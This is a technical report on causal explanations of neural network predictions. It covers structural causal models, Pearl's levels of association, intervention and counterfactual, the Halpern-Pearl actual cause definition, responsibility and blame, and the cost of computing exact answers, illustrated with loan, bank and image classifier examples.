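# Causal explanations of neural network predictions: structural models, actual causes and their uncertainty

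## Structural causal models and three ways to apply them to a network

A causal explanation of a neural network's prediction identifies which inputs, concepts or internal parts of the network made a difference to that prediction. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit example data. Lenders use neural networks to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to read scans. Anyone with a copy of the network can write out the arithmetic that leads from an input to an output, but it can run to billions of steps, and reading it gives little idea why an applicant got a particular score. To find a causal explanation, a researcher runs an experiment, changing something, holding other things fixed, and checking whether the prediction changes. This requires exact definitions of "change" and "hold fixed",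 which most researchers in the field take from structural causal models.

### Variables, equations and contexts

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of variables and equations. Endogenous variables are those the modeller wants to explain, and each has one equation that computes its value from other variables. Exogenous variables are background factors whose values come from outside the model, such as the dryness of the wood in a model of a forest fire. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, writes an SCM as a pair M = (S, F), where S lists the variables with their possible values and F contains one function for each endogenous variable.

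The equations run in one direction, from causes to effects. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign to an assignment statement in a programming language. If lightning or a lit match starts a fire, then preventing both prevents the fire, but putting out the fire does not undo the lightning. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, which an outside action can change without changing the others. Most work also assumes the model is acyclic, meaning no variable affects itself through a loop. In an acyclic model, a context, which is one setting of all the background factors, determines the value of every variable, and solving the equations in causal order gives those values.

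An example with three variables comes from a loan model in Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. Let I = 1 mean that an applicant has a high income, E = 1 that the applicant has high expenses, and N = 1 that the applicant's cashflow is negative. The equations are:

- I = U₁
- E = I ⊕ U₂
- N = (E ∧ ¬I) ⊕ U₃

The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not", while ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two sides is 1. A background factor of 1 on the right of ⊕ flips the value given by the rest of the equation. Under these equations, high earners spend a lot and others do not, and people who spend a lot without earning a lot run out of money, with exceptions to both rules. Suppose half of all applicants have high incomes, the expenses value flips for 20 percent of applicants and the cashflow value for 10 percent, and these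 background factors are independent.

Among applicants with high expenses, four in five are high earners, who have a 10 percent chance of negative cashflow, while the rest have a 90 percent chance. The overall share with negative cashflow is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26 percent. This is the result of seeing E = 1, which statisticians write as P(N = 1 | E = 1).

An intervention that sets E = 1, written do(E = 1), replaces the equation E = I ⊕ U₂ with E = 1 and leaves the other two equations unchanged. Everyone now has high expenses, whatever they earn, so half of the people with high expenses are high earners. The share with negative cashflow rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 50 percent, because the intervention removes the association between high expenses and high income but keeps the effect of expenses on cashflow.

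### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The lowest is association, which concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Association is typically written P(y | x), and the 26 percent above is at this level. The second level is intervention, which concerns the result of an action, such as doubling a price. It is typically written P(y | do(x)), and the 50 percent is at this level. The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. Pearl's example is the salary Joe would earn had he finished college, given what he earns now with only two years of it.

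The levels form a hierarchy because information from a higher level answers questions at a lower one, but not the reverse. Old sales figures do not show what doubling the price would do, since conditions may have been different when the price was high. A controlled drug trial shows the drug's average effect, but not what would have happened to each patient who took it if they had gone without, because nobody can rerun the same weeks.

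This barrier concerns data taken alone. Causal assumptions can sometimes carry a researcher over it, as they do in the loan example. If income is the only common cause of expenses and cashflow, then

P(N = 1 | do(E = 1)) = Σᵢ P(N = 1 | E = 1, I = i) × P(I = i),

and every term on the right comes from passive records. The formula gives the 50 percent without any experiment. It weights the two income groups by their share of all applicants, where the associational figure weights them by their share of the big spenders. For some questions no such formula exists, and the answer is then not identifiable, a problem that returns later in connection with ambiguity in explanations.

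### Computing a counterfactual

Answering a counterfactual question with an SCM takes three steps, which Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) call abduction, action and prediction in their survey *Causal Machine Learning*. One such question is whether an applicant with a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow would still have had negative cashflow if their expenses had been low.

Abduction infers the background factors from what happened. The income is high, so U₁ = 1. Expenses followed income as usual, so U₂ = 0. The cashflow is negative, although a high earner's normally is not, so U₃ = 1. Action then replaces the equation for expenses with E = 0. Prediction solves the altered model with the inferred background factors, giving N = (0 ∧ 0) ⊕ 1 = 1, so the cashflow would still have been negative.

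The interventional answer is quite different. Among high earners in general, forcing expenses down leaves only 10 percent with negative cashflow. The counterfactual also uses the fact that this high earner was already in financial trouble. Something outside the model must account for that, and it carries over into the imagined situation.

When the record is incomplete, as it often is, abduction yields probabilities. Suppose the bank knows that expenses are high and cashflow is negative but has lost the income figure. There is a 0.04 / 0.13, or about 31 percent, probability that the applicant is a high earner with the cashflow flip. Otherwise, the applicant is a low earner without it. Low expenses would have made the cashflow positive for the low earner but not for the high earner, so the probability that it would still have been negative with low expenses is also about 31 percent.

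*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) describes how dropping a step from the procedure makes it answer questions lower in Pearl's hierarchy. Without abduction it answers interventional questions, and without action it answers associational ones.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual as the result of these three steps. The result therefore can't be checked against an independent standard, and it depends heavily on how background factors enter the model's equations. This standard procedure keeps the background of the actual case and replaces one of the equations. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops the opposite reading, which keeps the equations intact and infers that the background must have been different. Explanations of networks nearly always follow the standard procedure.

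### Three models of the same network

These definitions don't specify which variables to use when the system is a trained network. Researchers have built the causal model in three main ways, and the choice determines which claims an explanation can support.

**Independent inputs.** Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) observe in *Neural Network Attributions* that a network is already an SCM. Each neuron computes its value from the neurons in the layer below, and background factors fix the inputs. Substituting the hidden neurons' equations into one another eliminates those neurons and leaves one equation per output, y = f(x₁, …, x_k). The inputs have no arrows between them. They may share a hidden common cause, as neighbouring pixels do when they show the same object, but editing one pixel does not change the next.

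Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, state the condition formally: a set of variables is causally independent if, in every context, setting some of them does not change the values of the others. Causally independent inputs can still be strongly correlated. A hidden common cause does not distort the calculation, because it can affect the output only through the inputs, all of which the experimenter controls.

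With this model, we can work out what the network would have output if one entry of the input had been different and the rest the same. We only need to be able to run the network and choose which replacement values to try. The model assumes that the inputs do not cause one another. This assumption fails for some networks that process sequences, because they receive their own last output as their next input, so earlier inputs affect later ones.

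**Linked inputs.** Strobel and colleagues place an SCM of the applicant's circumstances in front of the network. Their full model adds two variables to the three above: whether the applicant has a guarantor, and whether the loan leaves the bank with unsecured exposure. Negative cashflow without a guarantor normally causes unsecured exposure. Their example applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network returns a default risk of 0.66, above the bank's "high risk" threshold of 0.5.

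Suppose someone asks what the score would have been without the high income. If the inputs are independent, only the income entry changes, and the network receives low income, high expenses and negative cashflow. If the inputs are linked, the equations first determine how the change in income affects the other inputs. This applicant's expenses depend on income, so they fall too, but the cashflow stays negative because of its background factor. The network then receives low income, low expenses and negative cashflow. It may well score the two forms differently. Both scores are correct, but the first reflects a change in the income entry alone, while the second also includes the effect of income on expenses.

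The linked model requires an SCM, which Strobel and colleagues assume is given and describes the real dependencies accurately. Experts may have written it, or an algorithm may have learned it from data. If an arrow is in the wrong place, changes will propagate to the wrong inputs, and nothing in the network will reveal the error. Halpern and Pearl openly accept that causal conclusions depend on the chosen model. Two closely related models can imply different answers about whether one event caused another, and in their view people should then debate which model better represents the situation.

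**Internal parts.** A researcher can also keep the hidden neurons, or whole layers, as variables and intervene on them. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note that in one sense every causal fact at this level is already available, since the weights and activation functions are the equations. Researchers can measure and change neurons "with perfect precision and accuracy", which nobody can do with brains or economies. But there are too many of these facts for people to understand, so Geiger and colleagues ask when a small model with meaningful variables is a faithful simplification of the large one. In a typical test, called an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input but set some internal variables to the values they take on another input, then check whether the output changes as the small model predicts.

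Some researchers have fitted an approximate SCM to a network's internal parts. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) did this for image classifiers, using the network's filters (small pattern detectors that slide across a picture) as variables. A full probability table for one filter with 256 parents would need about 10⁷⁷ entries, so they reduced each filter's response to a single number and used regression to predict it from the previous layer.

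They then compared the fitted model's classification accuracy with the network's own. The two were close for VGG19, at 90.2 percent for the fitted model and 91 percent for the network, but far apart for ResNet32, at 72.7 and 92.4 percent. For the small network LeNet5, the fitted model scored higher than the network, at 83.0 against 70.6 percent, which is also a mismatch if the aim is to describe the network. Intervening on such a model tells us about the network only as far as the fit holds.

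Pearl's levels also apply to a network's internal parts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* with a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, the evidence is associational, and the layer may play no part in producing the refusal. Replacing the activations is an intervention. If it changes how often the model refuses, the layer matters under the conditions tested, but this does not show that the layer is the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold up against new ways of tricking the model. A counterfactual claim specifies which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it wrongly complied.

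Joshi and colleagues regard such counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a change stated in plain numbers, since anyone with the weights can insert the numbers and run the prompt again. Their caution does apply to interpreting the change, because rerunning the prompt doesn't show whether the altered numbers correspond to a human concept such as "harmful", or whether the same edit would work on another prompt.

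### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Asking why a network called an applicant high risk is different from asking what would make that applicant less likely to default. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ when the network is wrong about the world. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with job recruitment. A researcher studying hiring asks whether race affects the chance of an interview. Someone explaining a model tells a candidate that the prediction would have changed from "rejected" to "invited" if the résumé had mentioned Python and AI. The second statement relies on correlations the model learned in training, so it may be true of the model even if those skills have no effect on hiring elsewhere.

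Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the separation formal by giving every feature two variables, one for its true value in the world and one for the value given to the algorithm. In ordinary use the two values are equal. An experimenter can make them differ, for example by entering a different income without changing the person's actual income. To compute the effect on the output, the experimenter needs to know only that the inputs cause the output. This holds even when the causal order in the world is reversed, as when a network predicts a disease from symptoms that the disease causes.

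Seeing and setting still differ inside this narrower problem. Janzing and colleagues consider a function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input, with data in which both inputs are always equal and each is 0 or 1 half of the time. Among cases with x₂ = 1, the average output is 1. If one sets x₂ to 1 and lets x₁ vary as it usually does, the average output is ½, the same as with no intervention at all. The associational figure makes an ignored input look important. For inputs in a set T, their general rule is

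E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

where the remaining inputs keep their ordinary joint distribution. The choice between these two averages becomes important for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its features.

A network's response to an input is weak evidence about what causes the outcome in the world. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model in which raising the ice cream figure raises the predicted number of drownings, although ice cream does not cause drowning. They define the effect of an input as the change in the predicted probability when that input goes from 0 to 1 and the rest stay fixed, averaged over a dataset. They prove that, under four conditions, the inputs with a non-zero average effect are exactly the direct causes of the real outcome. The data must reflect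 the causal structure faithfully, the model must have learned the conditional probabilities precisely, no relevant variable may be missing, and no input may be a consequence of the outcome.

Under those conditions the ice cream problem disappears, because the weather would be among the inputs and ice cream would add no information to it. Unobserved causes produce false positives, and if a direct cause has no observed proxy, the effects can't be interpreted causally. The conditions are demanding, and the result covers only direct causes, so an input that affects the real-world outcome only through another input gets an average effect of zero.

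Explaining the model is much easier in practice than explaining the world, because one can observe both outcomes for the same individual. In the world, each person either receives a treatment or does not, and the other outcome is never observed. Shmueli and colleagues describe how researchers get around this by comparing groups and estimating averages. A network is a known function, so one can run it on the actual input and again on the altered one, then subtract the outputs. This gives the exact effect of that replacement on the prediction for that individual, without statistical estimation.

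Abduction also requires no inference, because the input is on record and a deterministic network has no other background variables. If a model draws random numbers, as chatbots usually do when choosing words, fixing the random seed makes those draws known too. The result is exact only for direct replacement. An average over a population still requires a sample of that population, and a linked-input model is only as good as its assumed equations, even though the last step from inputs to score remains exact.

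### From philosophy to networks

The idea of defining causes by what would have happened without them goes back at least to David Hume in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis gave it a modern formulation in 1973. Structural equations come from the social sciences and seem to have begun with Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. Halpern and Pearl combined these ideas in 2001, using structural equations to define an actual cause, a particular fact that brought about a particular outcome. Mark Hopkins and Pearl soon found a case in which that definition gave a doubtful answer, and Halpern and Pearl tightened it in the 2005 journal version. Part II of *Causes and Explanations*, a companion paper, made explanation depend on what the person asking already knows.

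More counterexamples appeared over the next ten years. Halpern responded in 2015 with a simpler definition that is also easier to compute. When testing a candidate cause under this definition, one may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had.

None of this work was about neural networks. Causal models of their internals appeared in 2018. That February, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, compressed a network's activations into a smaller set of concepts, intervened on those, and fitted a causal model to the results. Narendra and colleagues published their filter models in November, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied the effects of inputs in 2019. These early papers measured how strongly a part of the network or an input affects the output. Researchers began somewhat later to apply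 the Halpern-Pearl definition, a test for deciding whether a given feature value was a cause of a given prediction. Chockler and Halpern apply the 2015 version to image classifiers, and Strobel and colleagues apply it to loan scores.

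## When a feature value is an actual cause of a prediction

The simplest test of whether a feature value caused a prediction is the but-for test, which courts also use. The value is a but-for cause if the prediction changes when we change the value and recompute everything downstream from the structural equations.

This test fails when two factors are each enough for the outcome. In an example from Halpern, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match there. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so neither is a but-for cause of the fire. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, a related pattern, one factor causes the outcome and stops the other from causing it. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown, so her throw fails the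 test even though her rock broke the bottle.

The same problem arises in automated decisions. If a lender's model rejects anyone with a low income or a past default, changing only one of these entries won't reverse the rejection of an applicant who has both.

### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern's 2015 definition keeps the but-for test but allows the tester to hold other variables at the values they actually had. In its notation, (M, u) ⊨ φ means that the statement φ is true in model M and context u, and [X ← x′]φ means that φ would be true after the intervention do(X = x′). X can be one variable or several. X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if it meets three conditions:

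- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2: there is a set W of other endogenous variables, with actual values w, and there are alternative values x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- AC3: no strict subset of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2 is the but-for test applied under a contingency W, which may be empty and which some papers call a witness set. AC3 requires that the cause include no unnecessary parts. Without AC3, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

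Every but-for cause satisfies the definition, because W can be empty. For the bottle example, the model needs variables for whether each rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit, and the bottle breaks if either rock hits. In fact Billy's rock does not hit. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because if we remove it, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

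In the forest example, no contingency makes the lightning or the match a cause by itself. If we hold the match at its actual value, the arsonist still drops it, and the forest burns even without the lightning. Preventing the fire requires changing both, so the pair is the cause, and the lightning and the match are each *part of a cause*. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a but-for cause by itself.

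The 2001 and 2005 definitions don't separate these two cases. They let the tester suppose that the arsonist never dropped the match, so the lightning is a cause either way. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only A is a cause. Under the earlier ones, whether B is also a cause depends on how much A could have dumped. B is a cause if A could have dumped 50 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. The same would happen with a credit score that adds up points and compares the total with a cut-off.

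### Alice and the bank

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a bank that checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is a man, and rejects everyone else outright. Its procedure has three equations:

- check = male
- failed = check ∧ bad credit
- loan = male ∧ ¬failed

A bank rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit. Under the but-for test, neither her gender nor her credit caused the rejection. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and with good credit, she would still have been rejected for being a woman. The test gives the same result for both features, even though the bank never looked at her credit.

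The answer is different under the 2015 definition. For Alice, the actual values of "check" and "failed" are both 0, and the tester may hold either of them at 0.

| Change | Held at its actual value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| gender to male | nothing | rejected |
| gender to male | failed = 0 | granted |
| credit to good | anything | rejected |
| gender to male, credit to good | nothing | granted |

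Alice's gender meets AC2 with "failed" as the contingency, and holding "check" at 0 works equally well. Her credit never meets AC2, because the bank rejects every woman. Gender and credit together meet AC2 but not AC3, because gender alone is enough to meet AC2. So of Alice's two features, only her gender is a cause. For Bob, a man with bad credit, credit is a but-for cause. His gender is not a cause, because the bank would also have rejected him as a woman.

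We can remove the intermediate variables by substituting the first two equations into the third. This leaves loan = male ∧ good credit, which gives every applicant the same decision as the original model. In this smaller model, Alice is approved only if we change both her gender and her credit, so only the pair is a cause, as in the forest fire example.

A model of a network that contains only independent inputs and an output is always of this smaller kind. Holding the other inputs at their actual values has no effect, because they would have kept those values anyway. An actual cause is then a minimal set of input values whose joint change alters the prediction. Someone who trained a network to copy the bank's decisions perfectly and examined only its inputs and outputs would report that gender and credit together caused Alice's rejection. To discover that only one path was active, they would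 need variables for the intermediate steps, taken from the bank's known procedure or from inside the network. Even then, two networks that give the same output for every input may compute it by different steps, so the same prediction can have different causes in each.

Halpern regards this dependence on variables as a merit. If the forest model also includes a variable for whether the fire came from lightning alone, from the match alone or from both, the lightning and the match become separate causes. If it includes only a variable for whether the match alone started the fire, the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern argues that a modeller who includes the mechanism evidently cares about it. This is reasonable when everyone agrees on the mechanism. But it also lets an analyst change what counts as a cause by choosing the variables, so a claim about what caused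 a network's prediction means little without the list of variables used.

Alice's verdict is also open to doubt. In another of Halpern's examples, from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Halpern finds this unreasonable, because the antidote only neutralised a danger that it had brought about. He therefore excludes abnormal situations, such as the assassin poisoning coffee that contains no antidote.

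Once we take Alice's bad credit as given, however, her case has the same structure. Being a woman guarantees the rejection and blocks the other route to it, just as the antidote guarantees survival and blocks the other route, coffee without poison. To identify gender as the cause, we have to consider a situation in which a man with bad credit does not fail the check, which breaks the bank's rules as plainly as the assassin would break his plan. If we exclude that situation, the pair becomes the cause again. We can't justify treating the two stories differently from the equations alone. Doing so requires a separate judgement about which departures from normal to allow.

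### Responsibility

A vote either is a cause of an election result or is not, so causation alone does not distinguish a winning vote in an 11 to 0 election from one in a 6 to 5 election. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. At 11 to 0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. At 6 to 5, each majority vote is already decisive, so each majority voter has responsibility 1 and the losing voters have 0.

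That version uses the 2001 definition of a cause, which lets other variables take values they did not actually have. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) gives the version for the 2015 definition. A candidate's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the smallest total number of variables in a cause containing the candidate and in its contingency. When the vote is 11 to 0, any six votes together form a cause, so k = 6 and each voter again has responsibility 1/6. Suzy has responsibility 1/2, because her throw is changed and one miss is held fixed, which makes k = 2.

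Alice's gender has responsibility 1/2 in both models of the bank, because one variable changes and one stays fixed in the full model, and two change in the smaller one. Her credit has responsibility 0 in the full model and 1/2 in the smaller one. Leaving out the credit check therefore gives her credit, which is irrelevant, the same responsibility as her gender, which is the real cause.

A value's responsibility score measures how close the outcome came to depending on that value. The scores are not shares of a whole, since the eleven voters' scores add up to 11/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that responsibility in general does not behave like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1.

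Computing the score requires only the ability to run the classifier. In *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, Bertossi (2026) describes a classifier with four binary inputs that labels the input (1, 0, 0, 1) as 0. Flipping the first value changes the label, so it has responsibility 1. Flipping the second value alone doesn't change the label, but flipping it together with the third and fourth does. Flipping only the third and fourth has no effect. If no smaller set of extra flips works, the second value has responsibility 1/3.

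Calculating responsibility requires knowing the model and the context. When these are uncertain, Chockler and Halpern average responsibility over the possibilities and call the result the degree of blame. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. Similarly, an analyst who thought the two models of the bank were equally likely would assign blame of 1/2 to Alice's gender and 1/4 to her credit.

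### Sufficient causes and explanations

An actual cause identifies what would have to be different. People also want to know what secured the outcome, and for this Chockler and Halpern use a definition from Halpern's 2016 book. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in (M, u) if it meets four conditions:

- SC1: X = x and φ both hold in (M, u).
- SC2: in (M, u), at least one member of X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ.
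- SC3: whatever the context u′, setting X to x brings about φ, or in symbols (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ.
- SC4: no strict subset of X meets SC1 to SC3.

Alice's case shows why SC2 is needed. Bad credit meets SC3 because it guarantees rejection for everyone, since men with bad credit fail the check and the bank rejects women regardless of credit. But in the full model, bad credit is not a sufficient cause of her rejection, because it is not part of any actual cause and so fails SC2. Her gender meets all four conditions.

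An explanation is relative to a set K of contexts, which usually represents what the person asking considers possible. X = x explains φ relative to K under these conditions:

- EX1: in every context in K where X = x and φ both hold, some member of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ, and in every context in K, setting X to x brings about φ.
- EX2: no strict subset of X meets EX1.
- EX3: X = x and φ both hold in at least one context in K.

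If K contains all four combinations of gender and credit, being a woman explains a rejection and bad credit does not. If K contains only men, bad credit does explain a rejection.

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) call an explanation nontrivial if K also contains a context in which the outcome occurs but the explanation does not hold. Someone who already knows that a patient spent years making asbestos products learns nothing from being given this as the reason for the lung cancer. Similarly, "the applicant was a woman" is a trivial explanation for someone who already knows it.

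Networks seldom meet EX1 in every context, so Chockler and Halpern also define a partial explanation with goodness (α, β). It needs a probability distribution over the contexts in K:

α ≤ Pr(some member of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ | X = x and φ hold)

β ≤ Pr([X ← x]φ)

Suppose half of the bank's applicants are men and half have bad credit, independently. Setting credit to "bad" always leads to rejection, so β can be 1. But among the rejected applicants with bad credit, credit played a part only for the men, who are half of that group, so α can be at most 0.5. Being a woman has goodness (1, 1).

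For an image classifier, β is the share of images that the network would label "cat" if, for example, the pixels of one cat's head were pasted into them. A head that fills most of the frame might produce the label in nearly every image, but a tiny one might produce it only in its original picture.

The two numbers can differ greatly. Chockler and Halpern construct a classifier for binary images whose label depends almost entirely on whether the number of zeros among all pixels except the first is even. The first pixel matters only when none of the others is zero. If there are 21 pixels, and all arrangements of the other 20 with an even number of zeros are equally likely, setting the first pixel to 0 gives a β of 0.9. But the pixel is part of an actual cause in only one of those 524,288 arrangements. A tool that reported only β would present an almost irrelevant pixel as a good explanation.

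### When the inputs are independent

Chockler and Halpern prove that full explanations are simpler when the inputs don't affect one another, every combination of input values occurs in some context, the output depends only on the inputs, and some change to the inputs would change the output. Under these conditions, SC1, SC3 and SC4 together imply SC2, so any minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction is connected to an actual cause.

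To see why, suppose that X = x guarantees the prediction. Take a smallest set Y of inputs whose joint change would alter the prediction. Y must include a member of X, because the prediction could not change if X kept its values. Because the inputs are independent, no contingency could allow a smaller part of Y to alter the prediction, so Y is an actual cause. A member of X is therefore part of an actual cause, as SC2 requires. A program searching for explanations in this setting only has to look for minimal sufficient sets. The theorem has no obvious counterpart for partial explanations, since α and β can come from different groups of images.

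Mothilal and colleagues used Halpern's definition in 2021 to compare ways of explaining classifiers, but with a stricter necessity clause. They required some subset of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself, whereas Halpern's definition lets other facts complete the cause. Chockler and Halpern show the difference with three voters who can each vote for a candidate or abstain. One vote is enough to win. If all three vote, any one vote explains the victory under Halpern's definition. The stricter clause oddly accepts only the fact that all three voted as an explanation, because the only actual cause in that case is the three votes together.

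The same problem arises with photographs. A network might recognise a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Each set is a good explanation of the label, but under the stricter clause, only all three sets combined count as one. Halpern's definition also fits the output of most image tools, a single region that is enough for the label.

Chockler and Halpern doubt that pixels are independent in practice, since a cat's ear in one place leads us to expect an eye below it. But this is only a correlation, which their condition allows. Their other example, a pair of coupled pixels, does violate the condition, because switching on the first pixel turns off the second even if the second has power. This example has the same structure as Suzy's and Billy's rocks, so the but-for test fails for the same reason.

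### Explaining "no tumour"

Hospitals also use classifiers whose most common output is that nothing is wrong. Chockler and Halpern argue that the definition of a partial explanation covers this case unchanged. A set of pixel values explains "no tumour" if fixing those values would lead to that label with high probability and at least one of the pixels belongs to a minimal set whose change would produce the label "tumour".

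Fewer than one person in a hundred develops a brain tumour in their lifetime. If a classifier finds no tumour in 99 percent of scans, fixing a single pixel at a harmless value will typically give a β of about 0.99. The α can also be high, because that pixel might have to change, along with many others, for a tumour to appear. The pixel then scores very well even though it gives the doctor no useful information.

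Chockler and Halpern propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring values of α and β very close to 1. An explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that rule out a tumour at each. Lowering β gives a shorter explanation that covers only the most suspicious regions, which is closer to how a radiologist would justify the finding to a colleague. The same scan can therefore have a long or a short explanation depending on the values the analyst picks, and a doctor would need to know those values to judge how much an explanation rules out.

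Knowledge of the subject can also help explain why something is absent from an image. Tumours look light on an MRI scan, so a grid of dark pixels spaced more closely than the width of the smallest tumour leaves no room for one. No such grid could explain why a photograph contains no cat, because cats vary too much in colour.

In 2024, Chockler and Halpern knew of no image tool that could explain why a classifier found something absent, such as a tumour. Existing tools ranked pixels by importance and built an explanation from the highest-ranked ones, but no pixel stands out in an image without a tumour, because the tumour could have been anywhere. Chockler and Halpern left a working algorithm to future research.

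### The cost of exact answers

Given a proposed cause, a contingency and replacement values, one run of the altered model is enough to check AC2. Finding the contingency and replacement values is hard. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single value is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every model. If the candidate is a set of values, one must also show that no proper subset of it works. This makes the problem complete for the class Dᵖ, which contains problems that require a yes to one NP question and a no to another.

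Testing for an actual cause is harder still under the earlier definitions. Under the 2001 version, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would require a search even with an instant solver for NP problems. Under the 2005 version, it is complete for a class that combines a Σ₂ᵖ question with the negation of another. The 2015 definition makes testing easier because it allows only actual values in the contingency, so the tester has to choose which variables to hold fixed but not what values to give them.

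Responsibility can still be hard to compute because it depends on the smallest cause and contingency. Alechina and colleagues prove that computing it under the 2015 definition is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general. According to Bertossi, computing it is intractable even for classifiers with binary inputs.

Alechina and colleagues also identify easier cases. In a monotone model, where no equation contains "not", a program can decide whether something is a cause in polynomial time, which means the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. Deciding responsibility remains NP-complete in these models, but it also takes polynomial time if the equations contain only "and". When the inputs are independent, monotonicity helps because adding a change can never undo the effect of the others. A set of changes is therefore minimal if dropping any one of them removes the effect. Checking this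 for a set of 30 inputs takes 30 tests, while a general function could require about a billion. Ordinary networks mix positive and negative weights, so they are not guaranteed to be monotone.

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets of pixels, too many to search exhaustively. Chockler and Halpern accept that exact explanations can't be computed for any but very small images, but they expect approximations to come very close except on very convoluted inputs. ReX, the subject of the next section, is one tool that computes such approximations. Exact search is still possible for small models with linked inputs. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with sampling in a score called probabilistic causal impact, discussed later in the report.

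### Rival definitions

Urbaniak and colleagues describe work by Sander Beckers that defines an actual cause differently, as a necessary element of some set of facts that suffices for the outcome. On a plain reading, the lightning and the match are then separate causes of the forest fire, because each suffices alone. The 2015 definition accepts only the pair as a cause. For an applicant with two disqualifying entries, the pair is the more useful answer, because it implies that correcting only one entry will not be enough. If the purpose is to list every entry that would have justified the rejection, Beckers's definition gives that list directly.

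Halpern and Pass keep the core of the 2015 definition but remove its dependence on structural equations. In their account, A is a cause of B if there is some fact C such that, had A been false and C still true, B would have been false. A must also be minimal. The definition works with any theory of counterfactuals, including those that allow backtracking, where a change to an event alters our view of what came before it. Halpern and Pass prove that their definition agrees with the 2015 one in causal models when C is a list of variable values.

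The two accounts can give different answers when C is such a list but counterfactuals are evaluated, as in David Lewis's theory, in the closest possible situation where A is false. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb, which he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away, and it explodes. Under the 2015 definition, his running away is a cause because he could have entered the right code, which would have prevented the explosion. Under the alternative, it is a cause only if he would have entered the right code had he stayed, so the answer depends on whether he knew the code. Halpern and Pass prefer this answer, but concede that the 2015 definition seems to give a better one if the code has only one digit.

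Many network inputs resemble the long code. AC2 is satisfied if *any* replacement value changes the prediction, even an unrealistic one. An applicant's income could therefore count as a cause of a rejection only because the network behaves erratically at some income that nobody has. This problem does not arise for a single feature with two possible values, because there is only one alternative to try. For incomes and pixel intensities, whether the actual value counts as a cause depends on which replacement values the analyst allows.

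## Approximate explanations when features are treated as independent

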